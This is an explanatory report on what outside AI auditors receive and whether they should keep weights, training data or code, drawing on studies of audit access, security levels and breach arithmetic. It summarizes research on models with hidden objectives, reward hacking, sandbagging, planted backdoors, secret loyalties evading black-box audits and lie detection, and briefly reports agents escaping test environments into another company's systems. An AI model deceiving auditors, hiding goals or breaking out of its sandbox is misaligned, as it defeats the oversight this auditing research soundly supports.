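# Should AI auditors keep model weights, training data or source code after an audit?

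## What do AI auditors receive, and what can they be left holding?

In an AI audit, people from outside an AI company examine the company or a model it built. They may test whether the model can help with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them, or whether the developer's safety claims are true. Much of the information they need is secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of frontier developers, those whose systems are among the most capable, as based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors can still have some of that information when the audit ends.

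METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, often tests models before release. In a February account of its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) says that it gives the model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", makes a secret copy of its testing code for the project, and lets only the researchers on that evaluation generate or read the model's outputs. After the testing, METR might hold several thousand transcripts, the scores it computed from them, the secret code, notes of calls with the developer and a credential that still gives access to the model. The developer can easily revoke the credential, but the transcripts are harder to deal with. They are the evidence for any score METR publishes, but they may also contain reasoning that the developer hides from its customers, or a working method for getting past a safeguard. METR's account gives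 no deadline for disposing of any of this material.

METR would not, in this example, hold the model itself. It would have sent prompts to the developer and received answers.

### Weights, training data, source code and derived material

Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware has the whole product and can run it without the developer, who then cannot monitor its use, withdraw access or repair a fault. Further training can also remove the model's refusals. According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the British defence think tank RUSI, Meta sent its LLaMA model, weights included, to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

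Training data is sensitive largely because it can contain the personal details and copyrighted works of people who had no part in the model or the audit. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report from NTIA, gives the example of an auditor who may need loan applicants' records to check a lending model for discrimination. The developer also has a secret to protect, because a competitor could imitate the way it selects and filters data.

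Source code, the human-readable programs that train, serve or safeguard a model, reveals a developer's methods. Hurel and colleagues treat the loss of such knowledge as a separate danger from model theft. They call it "capability reconstruction", in which a thief learns enough to build a similar model without obtaining the original. Code can also expose security flaws in a service that is still running. It may stay valuable longer than weights, since a developer replaces its models often and reuses many of its methods in the next one.

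Derived material is what the audit itself produces: transcripts, scores, notes, and recorded activations, which are the intermediate numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt. This material can be dangerous, even though an auditor will naturally regard it as its own work. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that an evaluator's strategies for bypassing safeguards, its custom training sets and the weaknesses it finds in safety classifiers (the filters that screen prompts and answers) could aid misuse if it stores them badly. Someone could also use a large enough archive of outputs for distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one. An auditor's archive is probably small for that purpose, though it may include raw reasoning that ordinary customers cannot collect.

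### Who the auditors are

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals of their own, work by agreement with the developer. What they must return or destroy depends mainly on the contract.

Governments have also set up testing institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models before release under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes access to several versions of their safety classifiers, along with details of how the safeguards work and where they were known to fail. An attacker could use this information as a guide, and neither institute needed model weights to obtain it.

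A regulator such as the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, can demand material that an evaluator would have to negotiate for. A public body may also be legally required to keep or delete records, regardless of what the developer wants. Hurel and colleagues exclude regulators and law enforcement from their study, so their security advice does not cover the bodies with the strongest powers.

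### Seeing, copying and keeping

Disputes about audit access tend to conflate three decisions: what the auditor may see, whether a copy leaves the developer, and how long any copy lasts. Most of the technical literature is about the first. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each including everything the level below it allows. They drew up these levels to help specify the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires.

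| Level | What the auditor can do with the model | What the auditor learns about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, including the reasoning; try earlier versions and versions without safety training; switch filters on and off | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, the safeguards in place | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Fine-tune the model on the auditor's own data; change how it picks words; see the probability it gives each word | Settings used in deployment, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
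| AL3, white-box | Read and alter activations; use gradients, the signals that guide training; fine-tune with a custom objective; inspect the filters directly | A detailed breakdown of the training data and its curation, full internal test reports, safety datasets | More than 20 business days |

Nothing in the AL3 row requires the auditor to take a copy of the weights. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's internal state differs when it lies. The auditor sends a prompt through an interface and names the layers of the network to record. The developer's server runs the model and returns the recorded numbers, called activations. The auditor is left with these activations, while the weights stay on the server. Working on the developer's premises can also let an auditor examine the model without taking the weights away.

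The separation still lets some information through. A language model scores every word in its vocabulary by multiplying a much shorter internal vector, of length *h*, by a fixed matrix. The lists of scores therefore vary in at most *h* independent directions, however many an outsider collects. By counting those directions, the outsider can learn *h*, a detail of the architecture that developers often keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which richer access, to activations and gradients, may let an attacker recover whole layers or even weights. If an interface returns unlimited internals, an auditor could gradually recover parts of the model, so limits on the volume of returned data matter as much as the ban on taking the file.

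The label "AL3" also has two meanings. Charnock and colleagues ask for activations, gradients and a breakdown of the training data at this level, while Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the three levels, include full access to the weights and the full training data. A developer that promises AL3 could mean either. Even the wider version covers only reading the material and doesn't address whether auditors can take it away. Neither version mentions source code, although governments and auditors may want to examine it.

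How long an auditor keeps material doesn't depend on how deep its access was. An auditor could receive weights for three weeks and then destroy them, or keep black-box transcripts for ten years. Keeping material is probably more important when access is short. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and a team with so little time has to do some of its analysis afterward, using what it saved.

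Auditors also leave with what they have learned. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Deletion clauses can't prevent this, so the remedies are restrictions on the evaluators themselves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for visiting assessors.

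### Data minimization, from personal data to trade secrets

The usual principle for deciding what to keep comes from privacy law. Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires anyone who handles personal data to collect it for a specified purpose, take no more than that purpose needs, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Strictly, "data minimization" refers to the second requirement, but in discussions of audits it usually covers the time limit as well. An auditor of a lending model would take applicants' outcomes and relevant characteristics, leave out their names if the test can do without them, and delete or anonymize the records once the audit no longer needed them.

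Hurel and colleagues include data minimization among the principles for securing outside access to frontier models, along with time-bound access and "least privilege", the rule that nobody gets more access than the task requires. Extending data minimization from personal data to trade secrets makes sense, but the two differ in ways that change how the principle works.

In privacy law, data minimization limits what an organization holds to what is necessary, and the person it protects is usually not the one under scrutiny. In an audit, the limit protects the company under examination, which may have its own reasons for wanting the auditor to hold less. What counts as "necessary" is then in dispute. If the developer alone decides what the audit needs, it can withhold evidence in the name of minimization, but if the auditor alone decides, the limit may have little effect.

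Auditors cannot rely on anonymization either. A privacy officer can often remove the names from a dataset and keep the rest, but no comparable edit makes a model's weights harmless while leaving them useful for re-testing. An auditor has to keep a substitute, such as a table of scores instead of the transcripts behind it, and each substitution makes the result harder to check.

The hardest question is when the purpose ends. If the purpose was to test a model before release, it ends at release, and nearly everything can be deleted. If it was to support a published finding, it lasts as long as anyone relies on or contests that finding. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. That may be a reason to delete early, but an outdated finding can still matter in a dispute over what the developer knew at the time. An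 agreement whose only limit is "as long as necessary" leaves open when the purpose ends.

When training data or transcripts contain personal data, the GDPR's limits still apply to them, alongside the duty to protect the developer's secrets.

### What the public record shows

No published account examined here describes an outside evaluator holding the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer does not release them. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, and that no frontier company appeared to have disclosed training data beyond the topic-level information in AL1. They relied on public information, so private arrangements could have gone further. In an August security update, METR (2026) sorts the company data it works with into four categories, and does not list weights in either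 of the two most sensitive. The most sensitive category covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents, and the next covers outputs from private models and the keys to access them.

Public statements can sound as if auditors received model weights when they may only have had access to the models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI wrote that it had provided outside assessors with early checkpoints of its o3 model. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, but OpenAI also calls this "early access", which more likely means that the assessors could query those versions than that they received the files. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes accessing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but does not suggest that METR took copies of them.

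In the autumn of 2026, developers began giving evaluators deeper access from inside the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. OpenAI followed in November, signing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Working on company equipment partly settles whether evaluators keep copies, because what they see is on machines the developer controls.

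How much auditors see at OpenAI is less clear. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a Chinese news item relaying the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the four assessors may consult internal models, source code and training data. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes narrower access: six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents. Transluce adds that this is not comparable to an employee's access. The four agreements may differ, but Transluce's first-hand account of its own pilot deserves more weight than a broadcaster's summary.

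Transluce's announcement is unusually open about its conditions, explaining who approves the staff, how to escalate a disagreement, and what OpenAI may ask to redact. But it does not say what material Transluce may keep after the six weeks, such as notes, transcripts or the evidence behind a redacted passage. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access under custom contracts whose terms the public seldom sees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.

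## Which audits need weights, training data or source code?

An auditor who never receives a model's weights can't leak them, and nobody has to decide when to delete them. What auditors should keep therefore depends first on what each audit requires. For example, checking for discrimination in lending requires different material from searching for a hidden objective. Researchers have found few reasons for auditors to take away a copy of a model, though they have found good reasons to look inside one.

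### The argument against black-box audits

The best-known case for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024). As far as the public knew when it appeared, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly sent prompts and read the answers. Casper and colleagues argued that such testing can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. A developer that knew the test questions could also train the model to answer them well without fixing the fault.

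They give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor who can only prompt the model can compare the answers it gives to self-described liberals and conservatives, but finding no difference in a few hundred cases proves little. If the auditor can also read the model's activations, they can train a simple classifier to tell from these which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can do this, the model probably can't tailor its answers to the user's politics.

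Other tests depend on the model's internals. Gradients let an auditor calculate which change to a prompt is most likely to produce a harmful answer, while a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. Fine-tuning can bring back dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed.

Casper and colleagues distinguish full white-box access from "de facto white-box" access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy its parameters. In their list of techniques, only copying the parameters requires full access, and every test of the model that works with full access also works with de facto access. However, they were describing what a good interface could allow, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how to make one both flexible and secure.

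### Measuring what access is worth

Casper and colleagues compared what auditors could do with each kind of access, but they did not measure how much better the results would be. Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). They treat access as one of three resources, along with data (the number of queries the auditor can make) and compute (the size of the auditor's own analysis tool).

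Goyal and colleagues trained probes, small neural networks that each learn to answer one audit question from whatever information the auditor has. They trained probes for each combination of access, data and compute, tested them on unseen cases, and ran every combination 64 times. They then drew lines through the combinations that scored equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one line joins "deep access, few queries" to "shallow access, many queries", an auditor can make up for less access with more data.

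At the lowest level of access, an auditor sees only the model's final answer. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind that answer, and higher levels add activations, starting with the layer nearest the output and moving back toward the input. The experiments do not cover access to weights or training data, which remains a topic for future work.

**Fairness.** The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. For a model *f* and a group label *A*, the formula is:

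Δ = | E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | *A* = 0] |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with deliberately varied gaps and gave the probes between 4 and 100 of each model's answers. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the answers alone were enough. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate those averages.

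The auditor may not have to run most of those queries itself. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol in which the developer runs the model once on a publicly chosen sample and reports the statistics. Later auditors check those statistics by running the model on a small part of the sample. If *g* is the smallest difference the audit must detect, the full sample grows in proportion to 1/*g*², but the part each auditor runs grows only in proportion to 1/*g*. For a difference of 0.01, the developer would run roughly 10,000 evaluations and each auditor 100, ignoring constant factors.

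**Manipulated answers.** An auditor who works through a developer's interface has to trust that each answer is the model's response to the query the auditor sent. In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query and returns the model's response to another. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers and made the substitutions hard to spot by requiring the substitute query to resemble the original and produce the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

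With only the yes-or-no answer, the probes scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, and the first hidden layer, closest to the input, another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Extra queries stopped helping after about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped. With the deepest access, the probes still averaged only about 0.69, though this includes probes that had a single query per model to learn from. Detection also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. When the researchers chose substitutes only for their closeness to the original query, the raw score was enough for near-perfect detection.

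An auditor with a copy of the weights could run the query and compare the results, but a single run on a machine the auditor trusts would work just as well. The copy would be useless if the developer had handed over a model other than the one it deployed.

**Lies.** The third task used four language models whose weights anyone can download: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, where the number gives the billions of parameters. An instruction that the probe could not read told the model to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a simple statement was true. In one case Llama, under orders to deceive, replied that Bishkek was a Kyrgyz dish rather than a city. The probe had to pick out the lies. With the largest probe, the average AUROC across the four models was as follows:

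| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using 100 transcripts with one hidden layer slightly outperformed using 3,000 transcripts without one, so more data did not fully replace access to hidden layers. On Mistral, however, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers scored 0.88, against 0.85 for 100 transcripts with one layer, so an auditor could have accepted more queries instead of activations. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

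The probes did not need complete layers either. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over each reply and compressed the result from several thousand numbers to 256. Giving a simpler classifier the uncompressed layer raised its score by about 0.02 on Mistral and by less than 0.01 on the other models. An auditor might therefore be able to keep a small summary as evidence and discard the full activations.

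These high scores apply only to the kind of lie the probes were trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows the answer to a question from a user who states a harmful purpose. Training on more transcripts often lowered the scores on these other lies, perhaps because the probes learned features specific to the original ones. A regulator that demanded activations to catch lies would probably get scores much lower than 0.98.

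The study simulated the auditors in all three tasks, and a probe with a fixed set of queries can't follow up a strange answer as a person would. Two of the tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the third used benchmark conversations. The scores are also lower bounds, because another method might do better with the same resources. A better black-box method, for example, could shrink the advantage that the study attributes to access. The differences between tasks are probably more reliable than any particular number.

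### Searching for hidden objectives

Something a model conceals is especially hard to find when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) lists three approaches: analyzing the training data, questioning the model, and examining its weights or activations.

A 2025 auditing game by Samuel Marks and colleagues compared auditors with different access. The organizers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model's work is graded). Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only black-box access did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but one team's failure is weak evidence. The organizers also provided the weights and training data together, so the result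 doesn't show which mattered, or whether the successful teams needed copies.

Later experiments suggest that questioning can achieve more than the game implied. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel uncovered 7 of 10 behaviors that researchers had planted in test models. In a larger comparison, *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

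The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, in which a second AI model wrote fragments of raw text for the target to continue. Tools that used activations raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but did slightly worse than chat alone on models with the strongest training against confession.

This weakens the argument for white-box access but doesn't refute it. The investigator often failed to use good evidence, so a better one might get more from the same tools. In one case, a tool picked up features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues also report that black-box access was insufficient in another auditing game, where teams looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The most successful black-box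 tools also need a more flexible interface than an ordinary chat product, because the auditor must be able to remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply.

Flexible questioning can also miss some hidden behavior. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, but only when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. The behavior appeared in about 70% of conversations that met these conditions. Five black-box techniques found nothing unless the auditors already knew which politician the model favored, and even then the best detection rate was 17%, with only 30 replies for each test. Screening the training data helped, but Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, so their experiment can't show whether examining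 activations would have helped too.

### Training data and source code

Lamerton and Roger screened the data by having another AI model rate how concerning 100 random training conversations looked. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When one part in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the top rating was. At the higher rate, a sample of 100 would contain about twelve poisoned conversations, so more than half of them probably did not get the top rating.

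The auditor needed only a sample in this case, but a real attack could poison a much smaller share of the data. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a behavior that a secret trigger sets off, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. A sample of 100 documents from a web-scale dataset would almost certainly miss them. The auditor would have to screen the whole dataset, but it could do this on the developer's machines and take away only the suspicious passages. Even a complete screening might fail, because attackers may be able to write poisoned data that looks harmless.

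For other questions about training data, too, auditors need to search the data more than they need to keep a copy. Casper and colleagues point to audits of widely used datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material. They add that auditors may need the data to judge whether a developer's use of copyrighted work was lawful. An auditor checking whether a developer trained on a particular book has to search the dataset for it but doesn't need to keep the rest.

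There is less evidence about source code. Casper and colleagues value it largely because it saves time. An auditor with the developer's code does not have to work out the settings for fine-tuning a large model from scratch, which can take weeks or months. The developer could provide much the same benefit by running the code for the auditor. Reading the code matters more when the question is about the code itself, such as whether a safety filter covers every route by which users reach the model. Brundage and colleagues expect source code, training data and internal test results to become more important as auditors reach the limits of black-box analysis. Companies have resisted giving auditors source code. When lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call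 this claim unsubstantiated.

Investigators of an incident may need to query a model rather than hold a copy of its weights. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could have let them query it without transferring the weights.

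### The least material for each question

For tests of dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving auditors more access when the stakes are higher. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a model whose release depends on the result. The table applies the same approach to other audit questions. Its entries on fairness, manipulated answers and lies are based on experiments by Goyal and colleagues, while those on source code and incidents are based mainly on reasoning.

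| Audit question | Least material likely to answer it | Look inside? | Copy of weights, full dataset or codebase in the auditor's hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently on average? | Enough test cases and the model's answers to them | No | No |
| Does it have a dangerous capability? | Answers from a version without refusals; fine-tuning through an interface when the stakes are high | Sometimes | No |
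| Do its safeguards withstand attack? | Queries with filters on and off; gradients for the strongest attacks | Sometimes | No |
| Is a reply a lie? | The reply and a summary of one hidden layer, for familiar kinds of lie; no reliable method for unfamiliar kinds | Usually | No |
| Did the developer return the model's real answer? | Raw scores and activations from several layers, or a repeat run on a trusted machine | Yes | Useful, but a trusted run would do |
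| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Flexible prompting first, then activations and a search of the training data | Often | No |
| Does the training data contain poisoned, illegal or copyrighted material? | A search or automated screening of the whole dataset, plus the passages it flags | Yes, at the data | No |
| Does the code do what the developer claims? | The relevant code, and proof that the developer runs that version | Yes, at the code | No |
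| What happened in an incident? | Logs, and queries to the version involved | Yes, at the logs | No |

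## What harm can a retained copy do?

Few audits require the auditor to take copies away, but an auditor or authority could still end up with some. It might obtain the files by legal demand, keep them for later tests, or forget to delete them. The possible harm depends first on what was copied.

Someone who steals a model's weights can use them at once. Most other leaked records do harm because someone reads them, and a company can respond to some of those leaks by resetting passwords or changing a business plan. RAND, a US policy research organization, concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief with the weights would need only computing power and the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750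 words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million.

The developer's safeguards would not stop someone who stole the weights. Its safety filters run on its own servers, so they would not apply to a stolen copy. The copy would still be trained to refuse some requests, but Hurel and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training removed the refusals from Llama 2-Chat, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They also describe WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned an open model on malware-related data.

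The developer also cannot get stolen weights back. A court could order a known thief to delete the files, but nobody could prove that no other copy existed. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public, so an auditor that keeps an open model's weights does not add to the risk of theft.

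### The RUSI taskforce's ratings

Hurel and colleagues, who ran a RUSI taskforce on this subject, sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories and rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means the access is the main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access helps substantially, and "low" means it helps only indirectly.

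| Risk | What happens | Weights and other internals (read-only) | Training data | Evaluation data and results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | High | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by poisoning its training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low |
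| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Someone reveals material by mistake | High | High | High |
| Credential compromise | An attacker steals an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the authorized period and someone exploits it | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

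They treat "weaponization", the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome of these risks. They rate it medium for weights and training data and low for evaluation results.

Accidental exposure is the only risk rated high in all three columns. An auditor might secure the weights but leave its own test results in a badly configured cloud folder. The taskforce considered a mistake with either to be serious. The ratings do not cover source code separately.

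The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. They drew on 39 experts and three online workshops held between October and December 2025, with participants from AI developers, evaluators, government and civil society. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and the ratings do not estimate how often any of them will occur. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much outsiders may take from a developer, but Hurel and colleagues argue for making access secure, not for reducing it. The study's exclusion of government regulators matters more here, because many of the controls it recommends are contract terms, such as a duty to destroy data, and a regulator that obtains material by legal demand may never sign such a contract.

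### Access that outlives the audit

Hurel and colleagues mark the risk of access persistence "not applicable" for weights, training data and evaluation results, although the term seems to describe a retained copy exactly. They probably had accounts and connections in mind. They rate the risk high for access to computing infrastructure, for permission to alter a model's internals, and for tools connected to the model, where a hidden backdoor could let an attacker return. Their real-world example is a folder containing guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning, which an Anthropic contractor left open on the internet. They report no evidence that anyone misused it.

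A developer can close an account once it discovers a problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labeling companies obtained an unauthorized key to Anthropic's models. This route stayed open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. If the contractors had held the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

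For accounts, Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, end-of-audit checklists and searches for dormant logins. The developer can enforce most of these itself. For files an evaluator already has, they propose retention policies and contractual duties to destroy data, which the evaluator has to carry out.

Even a conscientious auditor may not know how many copies it has. RAND warns about backups, saved checkpoints and copies that a researcher meant to be temporary. An audit could produce all of these, along with versions that the auditor fine-tuned to remove refusals. A forgotten fine-tuned version would be more dangerous than the original, because a thief would not have to remove the refusals.

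### The least protected copy

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and found that strong defenses against one don't make up for weak defenses against another. The list includes targeting additional copies that have weaker protection. An attacker doesn't have to break into the developer if a copy at a small nonprofit or a government office is easier to reach.

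To compare protection, RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers that each should withstand.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
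| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

If a developer protects a model at SL3 and an auditor keeps a copy at SL2, a criminal group that the developer could keep out might be able to steal the auditor's copy. The auditor could raise its own security to SL3, but RAND found that cost and effort rise steeply with each level, and a small auditor has less money than the company it examines.

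Developers are not close to SL5, the top of this scale, either. RAND considered it unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements meant to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It would keep weights in isolated zones, each within a single facility, and physically limit how fast data can leave. A thief who defeated every other defense still could not extract such large files. An auditor who took a copy away would need an equally secure facility, or the copy would be easier to steal than the original.

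Anthropic's current commitments fall short of that. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 across the industry once models can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate AI research. Anthropic declines to promise this on its own. For the weapons threshold, it commits to protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard, which it judges by whether weights are protected against non-state attackers. In May 2025, Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from that standard's scope.

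The developer's copy may be the least secure. In *Security*, a presentation published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. A government agency that already runs facilities for top-secret material might guard a copy better than the developer does. But a second copy would give attackers another target. RAND's interviewees worried about people with special access for legal or compliance reasons. Such access can bypass many defenses at once, and the people who have it often know less about security than engineers do.

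A developer can also easily overlook evaluators when it strengthens its defenses. In 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The incidents that exposed the gap involved models reaching the internet from evaluators' test environments, not stolen weights. An auditor's copy would similarly be outside the developer's defenses.

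### Adding up the chance of a breach

Simple arithmetic shows how the number of copies and the length of storage combine. Suppose *n* organizations each hold a copy for *T* years, and each has an independent chance *p* of a breach in any year. One holder gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *p*. For nobody to lose the weights, this must happen *n* × *T* times, so the chance of at least one breach is:

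1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*)

With a yearly chance of 2%, five holders and five years, the exponent is 25 and the overall chance is about 40%. If the holders delete their copies after three months, the exponent falls to 1.25 and the overall chance to about 2.5%. These figures are illustrative, because the 2% is assumed, not measured. The table shows how much the overall chance depends on it.

| Yearly chance of a breach at each holder | One holder, five years | Five holders, five years | Five holders, three months |
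|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 10% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 6% |

Deleting copies early cuts the risk sharply in every row. Reducing the number of holders has the same effect, since one holder keeping a copy for five years carries the same risk as five holders each keeping one for a year.

The formula leaves out the risk from the developer's own copy. If the developer also has a 2% chance of a breach each year, it has about a 10% chance of losing the weights within five years even if no auditor receives them. Five auditors who keep their copies for the whole period raise the total risk to about 45%, while five who delete after three months raise it to about 12%. Deletion greatly reduces the total risk but can't bring it below the developer's own 10%.

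The assumption of independence is also unrealistic. Five auditors might use the same cloud provider or file-transfer software, and one flaw could then expose all of them. If each auditor's risk stays at 2% a year, the formula overstates the chance of at least one breach, because auditors with shared suppliers tend to be breached together. In the extreme case, where all five are breached or none is, the five-year chance falls from 40% to 10%. But a supplier that holds several companies' models is a more attractive target, which could push each auditor's yearly risk well above 2%.

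The yearly chance of a leak is also unlikely to stay constant. The risk may be highest at the start, when the developer sends out the files and many people begin using them. The press reported the LLaMA leak within weeks of Meta's release to researchers, so a rule requiring deletion after three months would not have prevented it. The risk could also grow during storage. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less-resourced attackers increasingly capable, and the defenses of an unmaintained archive would fall further behind those attackers each year.

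Deleting a copy can't undo an earlier theft, and the auditor may not know that one occurred. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. An auditor that finds no sign of a breach and deletes its copy on time still can't be certain that no stolen copy exists.

### What transcripts and results give away

An auditor that deletes a model's weights still has material derived from them, such as its outputs, and has better reasons to keep this material than to keep the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that need SL5 protection, because an adversary could use them for distillation or reverse engineering. Hurel and colleagues rate access to prompts and outputs as a medium risk for model theft. They cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through large-scale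 automated querying.

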